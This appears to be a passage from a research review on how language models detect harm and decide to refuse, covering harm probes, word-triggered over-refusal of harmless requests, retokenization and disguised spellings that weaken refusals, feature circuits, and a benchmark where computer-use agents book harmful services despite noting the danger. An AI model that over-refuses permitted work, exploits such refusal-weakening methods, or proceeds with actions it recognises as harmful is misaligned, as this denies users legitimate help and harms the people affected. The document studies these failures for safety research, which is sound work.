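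Percentages make models of different sizes easier to compare, and there is some support for using them. Chua and colleagues scored each layer by how distinct harm and refusal were, and by how well each direction matched between prompt and reply:

score = (1 − |cos(h, r)|) · (1 − |cos(h′, r′)|) · |cos(h, h′)| · |cos(r, r′)|.

Here h and r are the harm and refusal directions in the prompt, and h′ and r′ are those in the reply. When the researchers plotted the scores against relative depth, the curves for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models overlapped. The relative depth at which models resolve references seems to vary more. Biran and colleagues found the described entity at 19% of the depth of LLaMA 2 13B but at 34% in LLaMA 3 70B.

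Even if these figures came from a single model, they would not establish an order, because some record where a signal first appears, some where it peaks, and others the effects of interventions. A harm probe that performs well at layer 16 may already have worked at layer 10. The prompts also differ. The harm studies mostly used requests whose danger does not depend on working out what a word refers to, while the reference studies used harmless material. A model could represent the harm in "how do I make a bomb" halfway through its layers, but only represent it at a later layer for "fill the children's cups from bottle A", where the harm depends on what the bottle contains.

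Token position matters as well as depth. Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal at the end of the instruction, but in the lookup experiments the model retrieved the name at the last token of the whole prompt, and causal masking prevents earlier tokens from using information computed there. If the model retrieves the contents of bottle A only at the last template token, they can still affect refusal there, but a harm probe at the instruction's last token won't detect them.

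## How far harm probes and refusals respond to words alone

A harm probe may have learned to detect the wording of its training prompts instead of their danger. One way to check is to compare the probe with a classifier that takes only the words as input.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared harm probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences. The probes read the last token's activation, normally at the last layer. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 98% of the time, and the naive Bayes classifier scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The collections make it easy to score well from words alone. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests,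 contain unusually many words with openly negative associations, such as "steal".

The probes did badly on datasets they had not been trained on. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B, trained on harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca, recognised only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, far fewer than random guessing would find. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands, so the probe may have learned to tell questions from commands.

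### Two cues that probes pick up

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping its grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Gemma-3-4b-it probe trained on AdvBench and Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, correctly classified 100% of the original AdvBench prompts but only 27.5% of the cleaned ones. It labelled the other 72.5% as harmful. Across all combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%.

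The cleaning had removed alarming words, so they cannot explain these errors. The probes were evidently responding to the form of the sentences, which Wang and colleagues call instructional patterns. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the probes may have labelled the rephrased prompts harmless simply because they were unfamiliar. Similar probes had labelled most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. Rephrasing the harmful prompts in the same way would have tested this possibility.

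The second cue was trigger words. XSTest is a set of test prompts that includes safe requests with dangerous-sounding words, such as asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes labelled 40% to 80% of these safe requests as harmful.

Probes on the activations after the first layer already classified 94% to 98% of familiar prompts correctly. A single layer can gather information about the words at the last token, but it cannot first resolve a reference and then judge the result. With standard prompt collections, the first layer at which a harm probe succeeds is therefore almost useless as evidence of when the model judges harm.

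Maruyama and Pace found the same problem near the start of training. They computed harm directions at layer 15 in 39 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of the open model OLMo 3 7B. The directions from the early checkpoints ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about 90% of the time, although the network had barely begun to learn what words mean. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, their scores dropped to between about 60% and 80%.

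The scores on rewritten prompts improved with further training and were high again by the final checkpoints. The finished model's activations therefore contain information about harm that doesn't depend on the test prompts sharing words with the training prompts. Wang and colleagues also found that models could judge harm better than the probes suggested. When they asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, the answers were at least 96.5% correct on every set. However, they asked only about standard prompts, which word counts also sort well into harmful and harmless, and not about the cleaned prompts or XSTest.

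### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A stricter test uses pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in what they ask the model to do. It is difficult to write such pairs without leaving cues in the vocabulary about which prompt is harmful. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes one attempt, in which a running count of words that appeared too often on one side guided the writing. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with "never" only in the harmless request by 13,896. Further editing reduced the difference to 7,377.

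In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used 450 manually reviewed pairs of requests to test whether probes can separate harmful help from legitimate work on the same material. One request might ask for help deploying malicious software, and its partner for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. The main probe was the difference between average activations on AdvBench and Alpaca. Schwarz used the same method for five models, computing a separate direction for each, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests similar to those in training.

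On ordinary test prompts, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. On the main set of 70 pairs, this fell to between 70% and 86%. Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases. But the harmless request in one pair often scored higher than the harmful request in another, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless requests well. The table shows the results at the original thresholds.

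| Classifier, trained on ordinary prompts | Harmful requests detected | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of average activations | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Three other kinds of activation probe | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Two classifiers that see only the text | 73–79% | 66–80% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the main probe blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. The other kinds of probe blocked far fewer but missed at least a third of the harmful requests. The text-only classifiers' ability to rank requests fell even more, to between 54% and 57%, so the activation probes had learned something beyond vocabulary.

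The activations do contain the missing distinction. New classifiers that Schwarz trained on the pairs ranked requests correctly in at least 98% of held-out pairs, and in 93% to 98% of pairs from two other sets. However, a classifier given only word frequencies also reached 95.5% after the same training, and adding the activations to a text-based classifier did not measurably improve it. The wording therefore still contained cues, even though the pairs had been carefully matched.

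Schwarz's results also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues on XSTest. The main probes in *The Entanglement Wall* labelled at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe requests as harmful, compared with 40% to 80% in *False Sense of Security*. The two studies used different layers, token positions and thresholds, so how strongly a probe responds to alarming words depends partly on how researchers build it. Probe errors alone therefore cannot show what the model itself responds to.

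### How much one word changes a refusal

Newer models rarely refuse the safe requests in XSTest, which are classic examples of requests that sound unsafe. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the models tested refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest, but they still refused 15% to 45% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts written to provoke refusals.

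Some apparent refusals come from a separate input classifier rather than the chat model. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such a classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Only the model's own refusals can be evidence of how it processes words.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how individual words affect refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they added an unrelated harm word to the end of prompts that all eight models had answered, the refusal rate rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

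To find the cause, they appended 24 harm words to each of 96 prompts and compared each with a neutral word of similar length ("bomb" with "garden", for instance). They measured the difference between the two activations just before the model's reply and split it into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w).

Here p is the prompt and w is the pair of words. The vector μ is common to all combinations of prompt and word pair, A depends on the prompt, B on the word pair, and I is specific to each combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the squared length of the difference and B for only 15%, so different harm words moved the activation in largely the same direction. In all eight models, adding a multiple of μ caused refusals, and subtracting it removed 41% to 92% of the increase that the inserted word had caused.

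Zhang and colleagues then used this direction to score 71,583 words. They appended each word to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and measured how far the activation moved along μ. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved it most towards refusal. Words that describe a writing style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", moved it away from refusal. When added to new prompts, words with scores in the top 1% raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points, and words in the bottom 1% lowered it by 17.

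An added word may change what the model understands the request to be. When words from the top of a similar ranking caused refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of those refusals. A model that judged only the meaning of the whole request could also refuse in these cases, so these insertions don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning.

Replacing words with synonyms is a better test. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring word in each harmless OR-Bench prompt with the lowest-scoring synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 points across the models, while replacing a word with a score near zero changed them by only 1 to 5 points. Replacing the highest-scoring word in harmful prompts also reduced refusals, by 8 to 23 points. Two language models, rather than people, checked that the synonyms preserved the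 meaning, so some of the effect may come from small changes in the prompts' meaning.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately in requests to small open models. Harm had a much larger effect on refusal than alarming words, which mainly increased refusals of safe requests.

### How training can attach refusal to a word

Models may learn to respond to words alone from the standard phrases in their safety training. A typical training example pairs a harmful request with a fixed apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of the danger. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied which parts of the refusal they included.

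Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse 98% of the harmful requests in AdvBench whether or not the training replies included an apology. But it answered only 39% of the safe XSTest requests after training on replies with the apology, compared with 71% after training on explanations alone. The model trained with the apology refused to explain how to blow up either a balloon or a house, while the model trained on explanations alone refused only the request about the house.

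When Kim and Kim replaced the apology with a fixed "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% of the safe requests, so the apology's meaning was not the main problem. Any fixed opening may encourage a model to link its reply to simple features of the prompt.

Kim and Kim also tested this link directly by training five versions of the model on the same harmful requests. For each version, the apology appeared only in replies to requests with one particular word, about 51 of the 256. They then asked each version 50 harmless questions for every word. The table shows the share of these questions that the models answered.

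| Word in the harmless question | No apologies in training | Apologies tied to another word | Apologies tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drug" | 80% | 80–86% | 70% |
| "kill" | 82% | 80–86% | 76% |
| "money" | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| "steal" | 64% | 64–70% | 52% |
| "shoot" | 88% | 88–90% | 72% |

For every word, the version with apologies tied to that word answered the fewest questions. The effect is clearest for "shoot" and "steal". For "money", most of the drop occurred even when the apology was tied to a different word. For "kill", the difference is only a few questions. Still, about 50 examples were enough to make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests containing a given word.

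All the requests with the apology were harmful, so the model could also have learned to link the apology to certain kinds of harm. But the test questions were harmless, so it evidently learned to link the apology to the word too. Training like this could produce the word-based half of a parallel arrangement.

### The same text in different tokens

Changing words usually changes meaning at least slightly. Retokenization avoids this by dividing the same text into different tokens, so everything the text refers to stays the same. For example, a word that is normally one token could be split into two or three.

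Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained two probes on OLMo-2-7B at the last template token, using prompts with normal tokens. One probe separated harmful from harmless prompts. They call it a refusal probe because refusal is the main signal at that position. The other identified which of six topics a harmful prompt was about. They then tested both probes on 63 new harmful prompts, each divided into tokens in three ways: normally, in an unusual way chosen at random, and in an unusual way chosen because it weakened the model's refusals.

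| Tokens | Refusal probe detects the prompt as harmful | Topic probe is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 76% |
| Random division | 60% | 57% |
| Division that weakens refusal | 32% | 59% |

Topic accuracy stayed above the 35% that always guessing the most common topic would give, so the topic remained partly readable. The division that weakened refusal reduced topic accuracy no more than a random division did, but it reduced the refusal signal more. When Wolf and colleagues added a refusal direction to the activations for 80 retokenized prompts that had received unsafe answers, the model refused 79% of them. The later steps that turn the signal into a refusal therefore still worked, but the unusual tokens had not activated them.

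This is good evidence that safety behaviour depends on the form of the tokens, but weaker evidence that the model represented what the requests meant. A model could identify chemistry as the topic from a few recognisable words without working out what the user is asking for, and whether a request is harmful can depend on every part of it.

Training can also remove much of the problem. After Wolf and colleagues trained the model to respond to retokenized prompts as it did to normal ones, the original refusal probe detected 79% to 98% of harmful prompts that were split into tokens in ways chosen to weaken the retrained model's refusals. The training had to include harmful prompts for this to work. Training on harmless prompts alone brought the activations for retokenized harmful prompts closer to normal but left the probe's accuracy at 33%.

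### Why a late harm signal can also depend on words

These experiments test what a harm signal or refusal responds to, but the surface-first hypothesis is also about timing. The original words usually remain available in late layers, so a harm signal at layer 25 can respond to "bleach" just as one at layer 2 can, even if the model has computed by then that the cups will get lemonade.

Harm words seem to affect refusal late in processing in at least one model. In Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues compared activations at the inserted word with those just before the reply. At the word itself, most of the difference between a harm word and its neutral partner was specific to that word, and it barely predicted refusal. Just before the reply, the part shared by all harm words exceeded the word-specific part from layer 12 onwards, and it predicted refusal much better. MLPs in late layers produced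 73% of the final shift, while attention to the inserted word directly contributed 1%.

The model must have carried some information about the word to the end of the prompt before those MLPs could use it. That information may have been the word's identity, or may already have included a judgment that the word was dangerous. The measurements show only that the push towards refusal came late.

This adds a possibility that the three hypotheses leave out. A harm signal could form after the model has resolved the reference but still depend only on words. It would be equally strong for both bottle requests, as the surface-first hypothesis predicts, but it would appear after the contents of bottle A became readable. To support a surface-first order, an experiment would have to find a signal that is equally strong for both requests and appears before the contents become readable.

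Retokenization doesn't show when models judge harm either. Wolf and colleagues cite evidence that models reassemble split words over their early and middle layers. An early harm signal might miss a word that is still split, but a late one might also fail if the reassembled word differs slightly from its usual form.

Good performance on safe requests that sound unsafe also doesn't establish that a model resolves what words refer to before it judges harm. To recognise that killing a Python process is harmless, a model has to interpret "kill" together with the words around it, so it cannot be relying on a list of alarming words. But the phrase names its object directly, so a model could interpret it correctly without working out a referent, such as what a bottle holds or which of two people "he" refers to.

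## What feature circuits show about the path from concepts to refusal

Replacing or splitting words shows which inputs lead to refusals, but not how the model gets from input to refusal. Some researchers trace the steps in between by breaking activations down into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as bombs or apologies. A feature circuit is a chain in which some features help to activate others.

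### How attribution graphs work

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled the features by examining texts that activate them.

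An attribution graph shows how much each feature active on a given prompt contributes to later features and to a chosen word of the reply. The graph treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Where the substitute's activations differ from the original ones, the researchers add an error node, which represents the difference and has no interpretation.

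The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost features in Claude and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

### A direct request

When asked "How do I make a bomb?", Haiku refused, beginning its reply with "I". The graph for that first word contains the following steps:

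1. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons.
2. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb.
3. Those features activate others for requests about dangerous weapons.
4. Together with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, these activate general features for harmful requests and refusals.
5. The general features promote the word "I".

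This refusal depends on both the object and the action. But the request names the object directly, so the model has no reference to resolve.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined connections between features across many prompts and found that features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed into general harmful-request features. The specific features respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones respond mostly to chat conversations. Feature sets trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that models learn about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects this knowledge to a general signal that triggers refusal.

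A disguised request shows why the second step matters. In the request, the initials of some words spelled "bomb", and Haiku wrote the word out and began to comply before refusing in its next sentence. According to the graph, the model assembled the letters without first representing the concept. Features for bombs were active after it wrote "BOMB", but features for making a bomb became active only when it wrote "To make a bomb".

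The researchers then activated one of the bomb-making features at the word "BOMB", at ten times the strength it later reached, which could make the model refuse immediately. Boosting more general bomb features never made refusal the most likely reply. The model had identified the bomb but had not connected it to the act of making one, even though it had already written the word in its reply.

### A word spelled out in letters

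Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, examined a prompt that gave "bomb" as four separate letters and told Haiku to put them together and explain how to make one. Haiku refused. In the graph, the letters combined to activate bomb features, which fed into features for harmful requests and refusals. The graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had only a weak influence on one early harmful-request feature.

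If the verb matters so little, changing it should not stop Haiku from refusing. Chen and Lindsey replaced "make" with "detect", which turned the prompt into a harmless safety question, and Haiku still refused. The table compares its replies to the direct request, the disguised request and this question.

| How the prompt gives the word | The user asks how to make one | The user asks how to detect one |
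|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refused | Answered |
| Spelled out in separate letters | Refused | Refused |
| Hidden in the initials of other words | Partly answered, then refused | Answered |

When Haiku refused the spelled-out detection question, it wrote that it did not provide advice about "creating explosives or weapons", which the user had not requested. The model could still use the correct verb, because when the researchers suppressed the refusal features partway through that sentence, it continued with "bomb detection" instead. According to the graph, "creating" came from combining the bomb concept with a refusal that had already begun. The reason a model gives for refusing may therefore differ from what caused the refusal.

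In this case, the model resolved the concept but did not use its role in the request. A model doing the same with the bottles would work out that bottle A holds bleach, then refuse both to fill the children's cups from it and to clean the sink with it. It would pass a test that only swapped the bleach and lemonade, because it would refuse requests to use whichever bottle held bleach, but it would still misjudge what the user wanted to do.

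The bomb features alone cannot explain the refusal. One bomb feature that promoted several harmful-request features was more active on the normally written detection question, which Haiku answered. When Chen and Lindsey set this feature aside and traced the harmful-request features further back, they found mostly error nodes.

They speculate that the spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would confirm this. If they are right, a surface pattern triggered the refusal, even though the model had also resolved the word. If the error nodes instead carry information about the bomb, the circuit is closer to the referent-first order. The graph doesn't show which explanation is correct.

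The missing account of attention is another problem, because a model needs attention to connect an object to a verb elsewhere in the sentence. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a way to break attention down into features. Another update applies this kind of analysis to multiple-choice questions preceded by a statement of harmful intent. When the model withheld the correct answer, a feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interfered with the attention heads that select answers. A harm judgment can therefore affect a later lookup, so harm judgments and reference resolution may influence each other.

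### Harm features in open models

Researchers working with open models often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activation z at one layer as

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's activity, which is zero for most features. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of the activation that the features don't account for.

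Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for features at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B that influence the refusal direction at layer 15. For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, they found a feature for infectious disease. The model normally answered the question, but when they boosted this feature across the prompt, it refused and mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen. They tested only three prompts, which they wrote to be close to the border between refusal and compliance.

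Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they selected features that lay close to the refusal direction and influenced whether the model refused. They treated features common to all seven categories as refusal features and the others as harm features.

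They then set the harm features to −3 times their normal activity and measured the refusal features at the template tokens after the instruction. As a control, they did the same with 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| Effect of the intervention | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in refusal features, harm features reversed | 48% | 51% |
| Drop in refusal features, random features reversed | 5% | 19% |
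| Drop in the probability of "I", harm features reversed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in the probability of "I", random features reversed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the first group of features drives the second. It is weaker evidence that the first group represents harm, because the researchers defined that group by the categories its features appeared in, and all the candidate features were already close to the refusal direction. Some features in the group may be refusal features specific to one category.

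The experiment also does not show what activates the harm features. Many responded to a matching word; a feature for risky behaviour, for example, responded to "overdosing". Yeo and colleagues also compared blunt harmful prompts, which the models refused, with disguised versions, which they answered. The harm features were 49% less active on the disguised prompts in Gemma and 10% less active in Llama. The researchers suggest that the disguises replaced the harmful verbs that normally activate these features. In the bottle request, a feature that responds to the word "bleach" would be active in both versions, and the path from harm to refusal would look the same whether or not the model had resolved the reference.

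### What a feature's label can hide

The choice of example texts can make a feature seem more specific than it is. Chen and Lindsey found features that seemed to be about making bombs, based on the public texts used to illustrate them. When they tried more varied prompts, one of these features also responded to a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" and to code defining a class called Bomb. It was more active on the username "bombayrocks" than on "How to make a bomb". A feature whose label names a dangerous object may therefore partly detect a string of letters.

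In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched the same two open models for small sets of features whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers. Some features had labels related to harm or violence, but most had labels about punctuation or programming. The researchers suggest that the texts used to write the labels may have been unsuitable, or that the features represent general grammatical structure. They also sorted Llama's features into types of harm by which prompts activated them. When people sorted a sample using the labels and example texts, their choices matched this classification only 13.42% of the time.

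Many of the features that mattered were inactive on the original prompts, including 77 of the 110 in Llama. The intervention failed more often without these 77. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues conclude that these are backup features, which become active when the researchers remove others.

However, 74% of Llama's backup features became active on template tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token comes before the request, so it can't carry information about the request. These features may therefore be a side effect of the intervention rather than a second way of detecting harm. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large.

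### When a harmful meaning appears after the refusal layer

Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that a word's harmful contextual meaning appeared in Llama-3-8B-Instruct only after layer 12, the layer chosen for the refusal direction. They suspect that refusal relies mostly on early representations, so the model checks the word before its meaning has changed. If they are right, this would support the view that models judge harm before resolving what words refer to.

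Researchers choose the layer for the refusal direction because its vector works best for controlling refusal. That doesn't make layer 12 special in normal processing, so it doesn't support the argument's assumption that the model checks for harm there. The choice also varies between studies. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yeo and colleagues chose layer 11, while Prakash, Yeo and colleagues chose layer 13.

Other methods point to different layers. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) traced refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to MLP outputs concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and layer 31, with little in between. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that many attention heads contribute to the refusal direction. The ten strongest, spread over layers 11 to 16, accounted for only 45% of the heads' measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. If refusal builds up over several layers like this, heads at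 layer 16 could still use a meaning that forms at layer 14, though the depth limit prevents heads at layer 12 from using it.

Late layers may affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found features for step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9, and features for apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. Removing a group of refusal-related features at layer 31 reduced formal refusals of 20 harmful prompts from 100% to 75%. Some of the other replies changed the subject or discussed the risks without directly providing harmful content.

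In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tested how closely a steering direction matches the model's normal processing. They used a refusal direction from layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, which are positive when the model is more likely than not to refuse. Without intervention, the log-odds averaged 4.9 for harmful prompts.

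Disrupting 3,000 connections that help produce the refusal signal before layer 15 reduced the log-odds of refusal to −9.7. Restoring only the signal along the refusal direction at layer 15 brought them back to 4.1. Much of the model's refusal can therefore pass through this direction. But the researchers selected the connections for their effect on that signal, so other routes may exist. Removing the direction only at layer 15 reduced the log-odds to −4.1, while removing it at all layers reduced them to −12.6, which suggests that other layers matter too.

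They also studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering along a direction at layer 20 cut the sycophancy score from 80 to 39. But swapping only that direction's signal between runs with sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions removed 30% of the difference the instructions made. A direction can therefore control a behaviour well while carrying only part of the signal that normally produces it.

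These results make layer 15 a plausible place to read the refusal signal in Qwen, but they don't show where the model first identifies harm. Lee, Breck and Arditi propose that the model computes whether to refuse in its early and middle layers, writes the result along the refusal direction in the middle layers and reads it in later ones. If they are right, the best layer for an intervention may come after the model has judged harm.

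Yona and colleagues offer a second explanation, which does not depend on the order of the layers. The word's representation may mix its ordinary and harmful meanings, with enough of the harmful meaning to produce a dangerous answer but too little to trigger refusal. As evidence, they report that a Gemma 3 model refused more often when the context gave more evidence of the harmful meaning. This suggests refusal can respond to contextual meaning if it is strong enough. But more context might also make the harmful meaning appear at an earlier layer, which would fit their first explanation as well.

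## Harm that arises only when separate facts are combined

The bottle request contains the word "bleach", which a harm signal that responds to words can detect. Other requests contain no alarming words. For example, a spa offers a hot tub session at 40 °C, and one of its guests is 22 weeks pregnant. Neither fact is worrying on its own, but booking the session for that guest is harmful because her midwife has told her to avoid water above 38 °C. To recognise the harm, a model has to combine a fact about the guest, a fact about the hot tub and the booking that links them.

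*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 such combinations into tests for computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. In the spa test, the user asks the agent to deal with an email requesting a session for a guest called Mei Lin. The agent opens the spa's website, checks the session, fills in a form and confirms the booking. The water temperature appears only on the session's page, and Mei's pregnancy appears only in the email or the spa's client record.

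### One task in several versions

Each harmful task has a harmless twin that differs in one fact. In the spa test, the twin's water is at 32 °C, so the same booking is safe. An agent that refuses a lot will fail the twin. In another version, the web pages stay the same, but the user adds a sentence saying that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. Comparing this version with the original shows how much of the harm occurs because the agent has to combine the facts itself.

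Zhou and colleagues checked that no single page revealed the danger. They showed pages to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and asked whether the task was safe to carry out. When the model saw all the pages, it objected to the harmful version 88 to 92 percentage points more often than to the twin. When it saw one page at a time, none of 600 tests found a reliable difference. But when the model had to answer either "proceed" or "stop", the page about the object produced a difference of 11 to 26 points on its own, because some objects are risky for some people. Leaving out the affected tasks did not change the main result.

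The website's log records what each agent booked. The table covers ten setups of open-weight and flagship models, mostly from Chinese companies, and five setups of proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Agents | Harm when the facts are only on screen | Harm when the user states the hazard | Harmless twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and flagship, without written reasoning | 70.9–91.6% | 7.4–22.0% | 93.1–99.6% |
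| Open-weight and flagship, with written reasoning | 17.5–51.9% | 1.1–6.4% | 91.8–98.0% |
| Proprietary | 0–3.6% | 0% | 24.2–83.6% |

The open-weight and flagship agents caused harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, compared with 1.1% to 22.0% when the user stated the hazard. They evidently had enough knowledge of such dangers to stop once a sentence put the facts together. Stating the hazard had less effect on two smaller models trained specifically to operate computers. OpenCUA-32B's rate of harm fell only from 82.2% to 71.6%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's did not fall at all.

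The proprietary models' harm rates are low partly because the models left many tasks unfinished. Three of the five setups completed at most 65.5% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort completed only 24.2%, mostly because it kept revisiting the same pages until it ran out of steps. Its harm rate of 0.2% is therefore weak evidence that it recognised the dangers. The evidence is better for Claude Opus 5.5, which caused no harm and completed 78.4% of the harmless tasks. It stopped and named a risk in 90.3% of the harmful tasks and 16.0% of the harmless ones.

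### Look-up and binding tasks

The spa task requires comparing two temperatures. Other tasks need no arithmetic, so they are more like the bottle request. In some, the agent has to notice that an item belongs to a category the person must avoid, such as a card with a button battery for a two-year-old. In others, it has to notice that the person at risk is on a list, such as a guest with a shellfish allergy in a group that will be served prawns. Zhou and colleagues report these look-up and binding tasks separately from those that involve quantities or changing records. The table gives average harm rates for the open-weight and flagship agents, and the range across setups when the user stated the hazard.

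| Type of task | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning | User states the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up and binding (38 tasks) | 63% | 33% | 0–7% |
| Quantities (57 tasks) | 80% | 36% | 0–33% |
| Changing records and assignments (55 tasks) | 89% | 49% | 2–26% |

Look-up and binding tasks were the easiest, but agents that did not write out their reasoning still caused harm in most of them. The proprietary models caused harm in at most 0.9% of these tasks.

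The closest match to the bottle request is among 18 tasks in which a page assigns items to people, such as lunchboxes to children, one of whom is allergic to peanuts. The danger depends on who gets which lunchbox, just as the danger in the bottle request depends on which bottle holds the bleach. The open-weight and flagship agents caused harm in 69% of these tasks on average, more than in any other kind. Binding can therefore be easy or hard, depending on whether the agent only has to find a person on a list or has to keep track of several pairs.

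### Recognising the danger and going ahead

The agents had nearly always seen the relevant facts. When a task required opening the page with the fact about the person, they opened it in at least 99.3% of runs.

To test whether the models understood what they had seen, Zhou and colleagues showed some of them the same pages outside the task and asked whether to proceed. When they wrote out their reasoning, these models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the twins. But as agents, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caused harm less often when it had said to stop, but still did so in 48% of those tasks, compared with 93% of the tasks it had said could proceed.

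Many agents also wrote down the conflict while working. A later version of the DeepSeek model did so in 81% to 87% of the runs in which it went on to cause harm. In one run, a client who smoked in bed was due to receive a paraffin-based ointment, which is a fire hazard. The agent wrote that the order should not go ahead, then placed it three steps later.

These results suggest that late resolution is not the whole explanation. If an agent failed only because it combined the facts at too high a layer, writing down the conflict should fix the problem, because the words would then be available to every layer. An agent that writes down the conflict and still confirms the booking must also be failing between recognising the harm and acting on it. That would fit the evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, although Zhou and colleagues did not examine activations.

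However, the agents could not see their own earlier reasoning. At each step, the model received its previous visible replies and actions, the current screenshot and the two before it. By the time the agent ordered the ointment, its input no longer included the warning it had written, and probably no longer included the email about the client's smoking. In some cases, agents that seemed to ignore a danger may no longer have had the information that revealed it.

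Zhou and colleagues tested this by recreating DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's runs up to the page where the next click would confirm the booking. They let one copy of each run continue, and in the other they first asked the model whether the action should go ahead. When the model reasoned in writing, it answered "stop" in 45% of harmful cases if the fact about the person was on that page, but in only 9% to 14% if it had read the fact earlier in the email. Asking the question reduced harmful confirmations from 64% to 37% when the fact was on the page, but by only about 4 points when it was in the email.

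The agent had therefore often stopped taking the danger into account by the final step. But forgetting can't explain why it confirmed 64% of the harmful bookings when the fact about the person was on the page in front of it.

Late resolution is still a plausible partial explanation for models that answer without written reasoning. When asked about the pages, these models said to stop 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks, but also 38% to 44% of the twins. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not mention the fact about the person in 98.8% of its harmful runs without reasoning.

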